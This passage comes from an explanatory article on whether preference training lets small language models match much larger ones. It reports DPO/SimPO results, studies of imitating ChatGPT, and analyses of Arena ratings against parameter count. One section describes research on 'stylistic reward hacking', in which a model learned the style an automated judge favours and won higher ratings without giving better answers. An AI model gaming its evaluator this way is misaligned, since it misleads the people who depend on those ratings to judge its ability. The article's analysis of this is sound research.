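Here |y| is the number of tokens in an answer. In the invented pair, the averages after DPO are −1.45 for the preferred answer and −1.25 for the rejected one. With β = 2 and γ = 1, which are within the recommended ranges, the expression inside σ is 2 × (−1.45) − 2 × (−1.25) − 1 = −1.4, and the loss is 1.62. SimPO would therefore still make large updates on this pair, while DPO would make only small ones.

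Dividing by length matters because every extra token lowers an answer's total log probability. If the loss used the total, the model would have to inflate the probabilities of long text for a long preferred answer to beat a short rejected one. When Meng and colleagues removed the division, a Mistral 7B model produced long, repetitive answers, and its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 fell from 21.5% to 11.9%. Dropping the reference model also cut training time by about 20%.

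The choice between DPO and SimPO matters less when the preference data are good. Meng and colleagues first trained the 8B instruct version of Llama 3 on pairs ranked by a fairly weak reward model. DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 40.3%, and SimPO reached 44.7%. When a stronger reward model ranked the pairs, the length-controlled rates rose to 48.2% for DPO and 53.7% for SimPO, and both methods had an ordinary win rate of 47.5%.

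### Zephyr-7B against Llama-2-Chat-70B

In late 2023, a 7B model from Hugging Face became the standard example of a small model that could match an aligned model ten times its size. To build it, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (*Zephyr*, 2023) started from Mistral-7B, a new base model that matched Meta's older 34B LLaMA on many tests. They tuned it on about 200,000 conversations generated by GPT-3.5 Turbo. They then applied DPO using UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts, each with answers from four models scored by GPT-4. For each prompt, they treated the highest-scoring answer as preferred and a random one of the other three as rejected. The process used no human labelling, and a training run took two to four hours on 16 GPUs.

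The larger model, Llama-2-Chat-70B, was trained with RLHF on a large amount of human feedback. Tunstall and colleagues reported the scores below. The last four tests are multiple-choice, including ARC (school science questions), HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions).

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Llama-2-Chat-70B |
|---|---|---|
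| MT-Bench | 7.34 | 6.86 |
| AlpacaEval (first baseline) | 90.6% | 92.7% |
| MMLU | 61.4 | 69.8 |
| ARC | 62.0 | 67.3 |
| HellaSwag | 84.5 | 87.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 57.4 | 44.9 |

Zephyr won on MT-Bench and came within the margin of error on AlpacaEval, both with GPT-4 as the judge. It lost three of the four knowledge and reasoning tests. Its win on the fourth, TruthfulQA, is doubtful because Ivison, Wang and colleagues later found, in *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), that UltraFeedback contained prompts from that test.

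Ivison and colleagues also ran both models through their own tests, where the gap looked wider. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Zephyr scored 28 and Llama-2-Chat-70B scored 59. Because Zephyr's training had ignored safety, it produced toxic text in response to 64% of prompts designed to elicit it, while the Llama model produced none. On AlpacaEval, with a fixed version of GPT-4 as the judge, Zephyr scored 86.3% and the Llama model 94.5%. Converted to ratings, the larger model's lead was about 175 points, compared with about 45 on the earlier run.

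Two other 70B models of the time were stronger than Llama-2-Chat-70B and beat Zephyr. WizardLM-70B scored 7.71 on MT-Bench, and Xwin-LM-70B, which had its own preference training, won 95.6% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval. Tunstall and colleagues suggested that matching them might require applying DPO to larger models.

Their experiments tested how much each training step contributed. With instruction tuning alone, the 7B model scored 6.64 on MT-Bench, only 0.22 below Llama-2-Chat-70B. One pass of DPO raised this to 7.00, and three passes produced the final 7.34. DPO without instruction tuning gave just 4.76 because the model never learned the format of a conversation. Another round of ordinary tuning on the best-rated UltraFeedback answers made the model slightly worse, so the comparison with a rejected answer added something that good examples alone did not. However, most of the gap with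 the 70B model had closed before DPO began.

### The same preference training at 7B, 13B and 70B

Zephyr's result compares models that differ in both base model and training recipe. Ivison and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI removed most of these differences. They tuned Llama 2 at 7B, 13B and 70B on the same set of about 326,000 examples to make Tülu 2, then trained every size with DPO on the UltraFeedback data, using Zephyr's settings. Each cell in the table gives the score before and after DPO.

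| Size | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 73.9 → 85.1 | 6.30 → 6.27 | 50.4 → 50.7 | 34.0 → 34.5 |
| 13B | 78.9 → 89.5 | 6.70 → 7.00 | 55.4 → 55.3 | 46.0 → 49.5 |
| 70B | 86.6 → 95.1 | 7.49 → 7.89 | 67.3 → 67.8 | 73.0 → 71.5 |

The claim about matching a larger tuned model holds up well on AlpacaEval. The 7B model with DPO won 85.1% of comparisons against the baseline, almost as many as the 70B model with only instruction tuning, and the 13B model with DPO did better than that 70B model. The models share an architecture, pretraining data and tuning examples, so this is much cleaner evidence than Zephyr's.

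The other columns support this case less. On MT-Bench, the 7B and 13B models with DPO scored well below the 70B model without it. On MMLU and GSM8K, DPO barely changed the gap between sizes. The preference data made GPT-4 more likely to prefer the small models' answers but did not add knowledge or mathematical skill.

The smaller Tülu 2 models matched the 70B model only when they had been trained with DPO and it had not. DPO added about 120 rating points on AlpacaEval at 7B, 145 at 13B and 190 at 70B. Scores near 95% convert to rating points imprecisely, so the increase with size may not be real, but there is no sign that small models benefited more.

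Replacing an older set of instruction-tuning examples with the new one, by contrast, improved the 7B model's average score over all tests by 13%, but the 70B model's by only 1%. Careful instruction tuning may therefore narrow the gap between sizes more than preference training does. In the same experiments, DPO on mostly English preference data lowered scores on questions in other languages by 2 points at 7B and by 18 at 70B.

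### Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B with SimPO

By 2024, preference training could outweigh a large difference in size within a model family on AlpacaEval 2.0. Meta's 70B instruct version of Llama 3 had a length-controlled win rate of 34.4% on that benchmark. Meng and colleagues applied SimPO, a preference-training method, to the 8B instruct version at three learning rates, which set how much each training step changes the model.

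| Llama 3 8B version | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's instruct version | 26.0% | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| SimPO, low learning rate | 38.8% | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| SimPO, slightly higher | 44.6% | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| SimPO, highest (released) | 53.7% | 57.4 | 54.9 |

All three SimPO versions beat the 70B model on this test. The released version scored high but lost 21 points in mathematics and 7 in general knowledge, and users reported the decline. But the middle version's win rate was ten percentage points above the 70B model's, and it lost almost nothing elsewhere, so the higher win rate did not require those losses. The comparison is again between a small model with an extra training stage, SimPO, and a large model without it.

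The team's strongest result came from the 9B version of Google's Gemma 2. They generated up to five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, used a reward model to pick the best and worst, and trained Gemma on those pairs. Its length-controlled win rate rose from 51.1% to 72.4%. GPT-4 Turbo's April 2024 version scored 55.0%, and the 70B Llama 3 model scored about half as high as the trained Gemma. Gemma's Arena-Hard score rose from 40.8% to 59.1%, and its scores for mathematics and knowledge barely changed.

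The model also rose in rankings based on human votes, moving from 36th place to 25th on Chatbot Arena by September 2024, the highest position for any model under 10B parameters. This is good evidence that the preference training produced answers people liked better. But its standing on Chatbot Arena was still lower than on AlpacaEval, where it outscored GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus.

Gemma was already ahead of the 70B Llama model before SimPO was applied. Google's original 9B version had a win rate of 51.1%, compared with 34.4% for the Llama model, and that lead came from Google's own training.

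### Gemma 3 27B among much larger models

Gemma 3 is a stronger case because people did the judging. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the 27B model a preliminary Chatbot Arena rating of 1338 as of March 2025. The report's text gives 1257 for Meta's Llama 3 405B, a dense model 15 times larger, but its leaderboard lists 1269 for that model and 1257 for the 70B Llama 3.3. With either figure, Gemma would be expected to win about 60% of votes against the 405B model, which Meta had also post-trained. Gemma ranked above DeepSeek-V3 (1318), which has 671B total and 37B active parameters, but below DeepSeek-R1 (1363), a reasoning model of the same size as V3.

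Gemma's training had several stages, and only the last used human preferences. During pretraining, Gemma learned to reproduce a larger teacher's probabilities for the next token, using a sample of 256 possible tokens at each position. The 27B model trained on 14 trillion tokens this way. Post-training began with further imitation of a large instruction-tuned teacher. Reinforcement learning followed, with rewards mainly from the results of running code, correct answers to mathematical problems, and reward models trained on human feedback.

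Gemma 3 27B is the same size as Gemma 2 27B, but its rating was 118 points higher, which amounts to winning about two votes in three. The score on MATH rose from 55.6 to 89.0. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the score rose only from 9.2 to 10.0, and within Gemma 3 it climbed steadily with size, from 2.2 at 1B to 10.0 at 27B. Better training greatly raised human preference and mathematical skill at constant size, but factual recall still depended on parameter count.

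Google DeepMind describes Gemma 3 27B as comparable to its closed model Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Arena's voters rated Gemma 36 points higher. But Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 24.9% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, two and a half times Gemma's share, and scored 17 percentage points higher on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

Mistral released Ministral 3 8B, a more recent model with documented preference training, in December 2025. It beat Gemma 3 12B on both judged chat tests in Mistral's evaluation. However, the difference in size is modest, and Ministral 3 8B was also trained to imitate larger models.

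### Teachers, base models and familiar judges

Almost all the small winners learned from a larger model. Zephyr was trained on conversations from GPT-3.5 Turbo and preferences from GPT-4. Gemma 3 learned from larger models in both pretraining and post-training. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) report in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* that Meta tuned its 3B Llama 3.2 model on answers from the 405B Llama 3.1. Part of a small model's success may therefore come indirectly from a larger model.

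Xu and colleagues tested how much the choice of teacher, the model that writes the training answers, affects win rate. They collected answers to the same 100,000 instructions from different chat models and tuned the same 4B base model separately on each set, with no preference training. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 6.6% with GPT-4 as the teacher, 16.1% with Gemma 2 9B and 19.2% with Qwen2.5 72B. Choosing answers by preference had a smaller effect. The tuned model scored 15.9% when a reward model picked the best of five Gemma 2 9B answers to each instruction, and 13.0% when the reward model picked the worst.

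The best teacher model was not always the largest. Gemma 2 9B was a better teacher than Gemma 2 27B, and the 70B Llama 3.1 was better than the 405B version. Xu and colleagues found that small models learn best from answers they could almost have produced themselves. They suspect that GPT-4 did badly as a teacher because its answers were shorter and the judge rated them lower, but the score already corrects for length, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

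For the smallest models, imitation may even work better than preference training, as the results for Mistral's 3B model and the small Qwen3 models suggest.

Part of Zephyr's advantage over Llama-2-Chat-70B also came from its newer base model, Mistral-7B, released in late 2023. The 7B versions of Zephyr and Tülu 2 went through the same DPO stage with the same preference data, but Zephyr scored 7.35 on MT-Bench in Ivison and colleagues' comparison and Tülu 2 scored 6.27. The difference of about 1.1 points exceeds the 0.7 that DPO added to Zephyr. Mistral-7B was a stronger base model than Tülu 2's, though the two projects also used different instruction data.

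The tests were also unusually favourable. GPT-4 scored the UltraFeedback answers that Zephyr and Tülu 2 learned from, and then judged both models on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. A model trained to produce answers that GPT-4 rates highly should do well when GPT-4 is the judge, a problem researchers now call preference leakage. Tunstall and colleagues called this their study's main limitation, since GPT-4 was known to give higher ratings to models that had learned from it. In the Interconnects newsletter post *RLHF progress*, one of Tülu 2's developers similarly questioned what small gains from a GPT-4 judge mean. The team kept the third pass of DPO on the 70B model, which was only marginally better than the second, for "mostly vibes reasons".

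### What preference training adds to one model

Comparing a model before and after preference training keeps the base model the same, but part of the gain may come from training towards the judge's preferences. Converted to rating points, the gains on AlpacaEval are about 85 for Zephyr, 120 to 190 for the three sizes of Tülu 2, 145 for the middle version of Llama 3 8B with SimPO and 160 for Gemma 2 9B. The last two gains came on top of post-training that Meta and Google had already done. With human labellers as judges, InstructGPT gained about 175 points over its instruction-tuned version.

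Most of these gains are close to those from a tenfold increase in size in the same experiments. Going from 7B to 70B added about 145 points to Tülu 2 before DPO, and going from 8B to 70B added about 70 to Meta's instruct versions of Llama 3. Preference training can therefore bring a small model's win rate close to that of a model ten times its size, at a tiny fraction of the cost of pretraining a larger model, as long as the larger model has not had equally good preference training.

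But the larger model's developer can apply the same methods. When Ivison and colleagues did so, the 70B model regained its lead, and in Anthropic's earlier experiments RLHF also added similar gains at every size. Preference training can justify choosing a particular small model over a particular large one only if the small model's training was better. Parameter count doesn't show which model had better training, and most developers publish too little about their preference data for a user to find out.

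## The case that win rates reward style rather than ability

Some researchers doubt that win rates measure ability well. A voter or an automated judge sees only two answers and must infer from them which model did better. Good answers often have a confident tone, a neat structure and plenty of detail, so readers treat these features as signs of quality. But a model can learn to produce them from a modest number of examples, while the knowledge behind a good answer takes far more training. On this view, a small model can tie with a large one by learning to sound like it, so the tie is weak evidence about the effect of size. Zephyr-7B fits this view, since it rivalled a 70B model in judged chat but scored less than half as well on school mathematics.

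### Imitating ChatGPT

In early 2023, many developers tuned open base models on ChatGPT's answers, and some reported that their models nearly matched it. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested how much of ChatGPT's ability such models acquire. They tuned GPT-2 (1.5B parameters) and two sizes of LLaMA (7B and 13B) on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Their main collection combined about 50,000 conversations users shared online, 27,000 answers from a research dataset and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord.

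About 70 crowdworkers compared the resulting models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model wrote each answer. They rated about 70% of the imitation answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. Because that figure includes ties, the win rate with ties counted as half could be anywhere from 35% (if all of those answers tied) to 70% (if none did). Even 35% would put the imitation model only about 110 rating points behind ChatGPT.

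However, tuning on the main collection did not improve scores on the ability tests MMLU, HumanEval (short programming problems) or Natural Questions (facts from Wikipedia), and adding more of the same data did not help. The researchers also tried a narrower dataset of 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of Natural Questions. The table gives scores on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT itself scored 31.

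| Tuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Main collection | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 factual questions | 22 | 27 |

The drop in scores after broad imitation may overstate how much knowledge the models lost. The test credits only exact matches, so a model that has learned to chat may lose points for giving a correct answer in a full sentence. Gudibande and colleagues themselves suggested that conversational training conflicts with the format of such tests. The narrow dataset probably taught the models how to give short factual answers more than it taught them new facts.

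The imitation models, by contrast, picked up ChatGPT's style almost completely. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the LLaMA base model also did so 13% of the time, and the model trained on the most imitation data did so 81% of the time. A second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt was also a list 83% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%, the same as ChatGPT's. When asked how one reinforcement learning method improves on another, the best imitation model wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its explanation was wrong throughout.

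Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers should build better base models instead of collecting more imitation data. Crowdworkers' ratings levelled off quickly as imitation data increased, but both ratings and test scores rose with the size of the base model. They argued that a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, which uses at least a thousand times as much text as tuning, and that tuning mainly teaches it to draw on that knowledge.

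"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" offers weaker evidence for the effect of size than it appears to, because LLaMA was much newer than GPT-2 and differed from it in training data as well as parameters. The paper acknowledges using size as a stand-in for the quality of the base model. Still, crowdworkers gave higher ratings to answers from the stronger base models, even though all the models were trained to imitate the same teacher. That is hard to explain if voters respond only to style.

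### What automated judges reward

Gudibande and colleagues did not use preference-based alignment, which might have taught their models more than copying did. In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues included it and asked whether a judge's preferences agree with results on tests with known answers.

The first comparison covered eight leading models on four leaderboards. HELM and LiveBench score models against known answers, while Chatbot Arena and Arena-Hard use preferences. HELM and LiveBench correlated at 0.94 with each other, and the two preference leaderboards at 0.81. Correlations between the two types were lower.

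| | HELM | LiveBench |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (human voters) | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Arena-Hard (automated judge) | 0.40 | 0.51 |

Human votes agreed with the known-answer tests better than the automated judge did, so doubts about automated judges don't apply equally to Arena. But eight models are too few for precise estimates. By the standard approximation, a measured correlation of 0.65 is compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to 0.93. Correlations also tend to be lower when only leading models are compared, because those models differ less from one another.

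Feuer and colleagues combined 19 existing tests into three scores, for world knowledge, instruction following and safety, and used them to compare versions of Llama 3 8B with different post-training. Each cell below gives the score before and after DPO on the UltraFeedback preference data.

| Instruction-tuning data | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
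| Tülu mixture | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

The model that the judge scored highest, Magpie with DPO, ranked fifth of six in both knowledge and instruction following. DPO raised its Arena-Hard score by the equivalent of about 200 rating points, while its knowledge score fell. The Tülu model without DPO had the highest knowledge score and the lowest judged score. Across the six models, the judged score correlates at about −0.6 with both knowledge and instruction following, and at about −0.2 with safety.

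Feuer and colleagues concluded that judges' preferences do not correlate with these three measures. The negative figures shouldn't be taken literally, since they come from only three datasets and depend heavily on one model. They do show that post-training can greatly raise a judged score without a matching gain in ability. But because all six models have 8B parameters, they can't show how often this lets a small model match a large one's judged score.

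To find out what the judge was rewarding, the researchers asked it to rate five qualities separately before giving an overall score. Averaged over four judges, the overall score correlated at 0.999 with style, 0.96 with completeness, 0.88 with correctness, 0.73 with safety and 0.11 with conciseness.

The figure for style doesn't prove that style determined the verdict, because the same judge produced all the ratings in one reply, and a good overall impression could have raised each of them. In a separate analysis of 12,000 judgments, a single underlying factor, which the researchers named "quality", accounted for much of the variation in style, completeness and correctness. The prompt also defined style as varied, creative writing without formulaic lists or summaries, whereas critics of leaderboards usually mean headings and bullet points.

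In a second experiment, the researchers changed the best-scoring model's answers in one of four ways and had GPT-4o mini judge them again.

| Change to every answer | Fall in judged score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive vocabulary | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

This is better evidence, because a judge that put accuracy first would have reacted more strongly to the errors. But the changes differed in size. The published example of a wrong answer alters only one sentence of a long plan for a chatbot, which then recommends inconsistent data formatting. The sarcastic version mocks the user throughout. A person who wanted help might also prefer the plan with one mistake.

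Feuer and colleagues used these results to explain why the judge had ranked one 8B model above GPT-4. They described the 8B model's answers as "verbose, didactic, blandly polite" and called the pattern stylistic reward hacking, meaning the model had learned to produce the style the judge rated highly instead of better answers. They studied only one judged test, Arena-Hard, and warned that others might behave differently.

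### Gemma 4 31B and its equals on Arena

Both studies used models that are now old and weak, so current models are a better test. In April 2026, Google's Gemma 4 31B ranked third among open models on Arena's text leaderboard, roughly level with three much larger mixture-of-experts models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 397B, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and Z.AI's GLM-5. Google's *Gemma 4* announcement claimed that the model "outcompetes models 20x its size". If win rates tracked general ability, these four models should also score similarly on tests of knowledge and long tasks.

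The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tested all four and published the results in its 2026 reviews *Gemma 4*, *Qwen3.5-397B-A17B*, *Kimi K2.5* and *GLM-5*. Its Intelligence Index combines ten tests, including science questions, programming and work with software tools. On version 4.0, Gemma scored 39, Qwen 45, Kimi 47 and GLM-5 50. Comparing scores across versions would be misleading because the company keeps making the index harder. *MiMo-V2.5-Pro vs Gemma 4 31B* lists a score of 19 for Gemma 4 31B on version 4.3.2, and the company's page on *Gemma 4 31B* lists a score of 4 on the version in use in November 2026.

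The knowledge test in the index is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which asks factual questions from many fields and lets a model decline to answer. It yields an accuracy A, the share of questions answered correctly, and a hallucination rate H, the share of the remaining questions to which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The headline score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones:

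index = 100 × (A − H × (1 − A))

Qwen3.5 397B, for example, had an accuracy of 30% and a hallucination rate of 88%. It therefore answered about 62% of all the questions wrongly (0.88 × 70), which gave it an index of 30 − 62 = −32. Two models with equal knowledge can score differently if one guesses more. When the test came out, Grok 4 and GPT-5 both had an accuracy of 39%, but their hallucination rates of 64% and 81% put them about ten points apart on the index.

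For long tasks, the table uses Artificial Analysis' Agentic Index, a combined score for work in which a model takes many steps and uses tools. GLM-5's score comes from Artificial Analysis' review. The scores for Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5 397B and Kimi K2.5 come from Design for Online, a model directory that republishes Artificial Analysis' scores.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Omniscience index | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Agentic Index |
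|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 31B | 31B | −45 | at most 28% | at least 45% | 48 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 397B | 17B | −32 | 30% | 88% | 60 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,000B | 32B | −11 | about 32% | 64% | 50 |
| GLM-5 | 744B | 40B | −1 | at most 30% | at most 44% | 63 |

An index of −45 means that Gemma's accuracy was 27.5% if it answered every question, and lower if it declined any. GLM-5's hallucination rate was at most 44%, because it was 56 percentage points below its predecessor's, which can't have exceeded 100%.

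Gemma therefore knew less than Qwen or Kimi, but the gap in accuracy could be as small as a few percentage points. Most of the difference between the three larger models comes from how often they guessed. GLM-5 had the best index because it declined far more questions, although its accuracy was no higher than Qwen's. The Decoder reports in *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* that accuracy on this test generally rises strongly with model size, but the hallucination rate does not. In the Gemma 4 family, for example, the two smallest models scored −20 and −24 on the index, far better than the 31B model.

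The gap is clearer on long tasks, where Gemma scored 15 points below GLM-5 and 12 below Qwen. The Qwen and Kimi figures appear to come from runs without extended reasoning, because the Intelligence Index scores listed beside them are about 5 and 10 points lower than those in the company's reviews. Gemma was run with reasoning, so the table probably understates its disadvantage.

Size doesn't fully explain this weakness. Qwen3.5 27B, which is slightly smaller than Gemma, scored 42 on the Intelligence Index, and Artificial Analysis attributed its lead over Gemma mainly to better performance on agentic tasks. The larger models also differ a great deal. On GDPval-AA, which has models produce documents, spreadsheets and slides for realistic office work, GLM-5 was rated 1412 and Qwen3.5 397B 1221. That gap implies that GLM-5 would win about 75% of their comparisons, although the two were close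 on Arena.

GDPval-AA helps expose this problem but is also subject to it. DeepLearning.AI's *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* explains that the benchmark's ratings come from blind comparisons between two models' work, judged by another language model, Gemini 3 Pro. A well-presented but mistaken spreadsheet could therefore be rated too highly.

The four models had similar standings on Arena despite real differences in knowledge, willingness to guess and performance on long tasks. This supports the claim that a tie in votes is weak evidence of equal ability. It doesn't show that Gemma matched the others through style, because Arena's text conversations may not have required the abilities it lacked.

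### What a tie can still show

Defenders of win rates can reply that style is part of what users want. A clear structure and a suitable tone make an explanation easier to follow, and therefore more useful. Gudibande and colleagues found that imitation also made models stay on task and produce less toxic text, which helps users even if the model has learned no new facts. The reply is weaker when presentation hides an error, as in the imitation model's confident account of reinforcement learning.

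Some small models also do well on tests where style can't help. Gemma 4 31B scored 86% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, in Artificial Analysis' evaluation. Design for Online lists almost the same score for Qwen3.5 397B, apparently without extended reasoning. AIBrew's *Google Gemma 4 31B* reports that the model scored 89.2% on the 2026 AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, compared with 20.8% for Gemma 3. The imitation models of 2023 showed no such gains on tests of ability. Gemma 4 must have learned more than ChatGPT's style, though its reasoning mode, which Gemma 3 lacked, probably accounts for part of the improvement.

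Gemma's architecture may be another reason. It is dense, so it has about as many active parameters as Kimi K2.5 and nearly twice as many as Qwen3.5 397B. By that measure, a tie is much less surprising. The other models' larger total parameter counts would still give them more room to store facts, which fits Gemma's lower accuracy on the knowledge test.

More recent small models have come close to much larger ones on scores that don't depend on Arena votes. Willison (2026) reported on *Simon Willison's Weblog* in August that Qwen 3.8 27B had scored 52 on the Intelligence Index, one point behind GLM-5.2 (753B parameters) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.7 trillion). An average can hide weaknesses in particular subjects, but a model has to earn most of such a score by answering correctly and completing tasks.

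Finally, many everyday prompts may not need what a larger model adds. Suppose a larger model wins 80% of the time on prompts that draw on its extra ability and 50% of the time on all others. If one prompt in ten draws on that ability, its overall win rate is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 50% = 53%, a lead of only about 21 rating points. The result would be the same if every prompt needed the ability but voters noticed the difference only one time in ten. In the first case most users lose nothing by choosing the smaller model, whereas in the second they get worse answers without realising it. Because the win rate is the same in both cases, telling them apart requires harder prompts, checks of whether the answers are correct, or ratings adjusted for length and formatting.

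## How closely size and ratings move together

If larger chat models do better, ratings should rise with parameter count. If training matters more than size, models of the same size should have very different ratings, and size should explain little of the variation. Both predictions can be tested with a list of models whose sizes and ratings are known.

The usual test fits a straight line to ratings against the logarithm of size, so going from 10B to 100B parameters counts as the same step as going from 100B to 1,000B. The slope b is the number of rating points gained per tenfold increase in size. The correlation r, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how closely the models follow the line, and r² is the share of the variation in ratings that size explains.

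### Google's chart of ten open models

Google DeepMind published a chart of Arena ratings against total parameters for ten open models with the release of Gemma 4 in April 2026. The table below adds active parameters, and uses the exact sizes from Google's model card for the two Gemma models and the developers' figures for the rest.

| Model | Rating, y | Total | Active | x = log10(total in B) | (x − x̄)(y − ȳ) |
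|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1451 | 30.7B | 30.7B | 1.487 | −18.7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 1442 | 25.2B | 3.8B | 1.401 | −13.0 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 1404 | 27B | 27B | 1.431 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 1416 | 122B | 10B | 2.086 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 1450 | 397B | 17B | 2.599 | 7.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1354 | 117B | 5.1B | 2.068 | 14.1 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 1416 | 675B | 41B | 2.829 | −6.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1425 | 685B | 37B | 2.836 | −1.1 |
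| GLM-5 | 1456 | 744B | 40B | 2.872 | 17.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1455 | 1,000B | 32B | 3.000 | 20.8 |

The averages are x̄ = 2.261 and ȳ = 1426.9. Gemma 4 31B is 0.774 below the average on the size scale and 24.1 points above the average rating, so it contributes −0.774 × 24.1 = −18.7 to the last column. A negative entry marks a small model with a high rating or a large model with a low one. The column adds up to 42.4. The squared deviations add up to 3.78 for x and 9,059 for y, which gives

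b = 42.4 / 3.78 ≈ 11 points per tenfold increase

r = 42.4 / √(3.78 × 9,059) ≈ 0.23

On this chart, a model ten times larger would be expected to win about 52% of its comparisons, and size explains about 5% of the variation in ratings.

Without the two Gemma models, the slope rises to 39 points and the correlation to 0.63, so size explains about 40% of the variation. Both correlations are very imprecise, with approximate 95% confidence intervals of −0.47 to 0.75 for the ten models and −0.14 to 0.92 for the eight.

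The three Qwen3.5 models come from one family, so they are a better test of size alone. Their ratings rise 38 points for each tenfold increase in size, which means the larger model would win about 55% of the time. The 397B model has almost fifteen times as many parameters as the 27B model but leads it by only 46 points, which corresponds to winning 57% of comparisons. Gemma 4 31B leads Qwen3.5 27B by 47 points at nearly the same size, so choosing a different developer made as much difference as moving from the smallest Qwen model on the chart to the largest.

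Small rating gaps on the chart mean little. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for the standard error of a rating, 400/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. After 10,000 comparisons, the error is still about 4 points, so the four models rated between 1450 and 1456 are effectively tied.

### How the choice of models changes the answer

Google chose the ten models, and it drew the chart to show how well Gemma 4 does for its size. Two of the three smallest models are Google's, and both have high ratings. Many other open models have about 30B parameters and much lower ratings, but the chart includes only one small model from another developer. A fairer sample would include more of these lower-rated models, which would probably make the line steeper.

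Removing the Gemma models isn't a neutral correction either, because they are real models that anyone can download. The fit without them describes only the other developers' models, which Google also selected for the chart.

The chart includes only leading models, which also hides much of the effect of size. A small model must be unusually good for its size to reach this group, while a large model can reach it with ordinary training.

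### A larger ranking from France

A bigger sample avoids some of these problems. compar:IA's *From votes to a leaderboard* ranks 112 models using votes and reactions from visitors who compare anonymous answers on a French government site. The ranking of 16 June 2026 gives sizes for 76 open models, from 3.8B to 1,600B parameters.

Across those 76 models, the correlation between score and log size is 0.52, with an uncertainty range of about 0.33 to 0.67. Scores rise by an average of 76 points for each tenfold increase in size. If the scores use the usual 400-point scale, a model ten times larger would beat the smaller one about 61% of the time. Size is clearly related to ratings, but it explains only 27% of the variation in them.

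Among the 24 open models in the same ranking with scores of at least 1050, the correlation between size and score is −0.15. Size has a clear effect across the whole list, but comparing only the top models would suggest that it has none.

Comparisons within model families, such as the judged scores of Qwen3 and Ministral 3, suggest that size matters most among smaller models. Google's Gemma 3 models score 1030 at 4B, 1063 at 12B and 1091 at 27B, a gain of about 73 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. Meta's July 2024 models score 872 at 8B, 929 at 70B and 915 at 405B. The two models that DeepSeek released in April 2026 both score 1058, although one has 284B parameters and the other 1,600B.

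The relative standing of particular models also differs between the two sites. GLM-5 scores 5 points above Gemma 4 31B on Google's chart but 91 points below it on compar:IA. Mistral Large 3, from a French company, has the highest score of any open model on compar:IA but ties for seventh on Google's chart. A change in users and prompts can shift a model's rating more than a tenfold increase in size does.

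### Total or active parameters

All these fits use total parameters. Using active parameters instead changes the size order of the three Qwen3.5 models. The dense 27B model has the most active parameters but the lowest rating. The 397B model has 17B active parameters and the highest rating, and the 122B model has 10B and the second-highest rating. The slope becomes −24 points per tenfold increase in active parameters. Three models are too few to establish that more active parameters make a model worse, but they show that choosing active over total parameters can reverse the sign of the slope.

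Across all ten models on Google's chart, ratings correlate more strongly with active parameters than with total parameters, with a correlation of 0.42 and a slope of 35 points for active parameters. The difference is due entirely to gpt-oss-120b, which has only 5.1B active parameters and by far the lowest rating. Without it, the correlation with active parameters falls to 0.01, while the correlation with total parameters stays about the same, at 0.25.

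The two larger Gemma 4 models come closer to a controlled comparison because they have the same developer and similar total parameter counts. The 31B model has eight times as many active parameters as the 26B model, but its rating is only 9 points higher. The gap in their scores is larger on some tests in Google's model card.

| Test | 12B dense | 26B (3.8B active) | 31B dense |
|---|---|---|---|
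| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 77.2% | 82.6% | 85.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions), no tools | 5.2% | 8.7% | 19.5% |
| Finding details in a long text | 43.4% | 44.1% | 66.4% |

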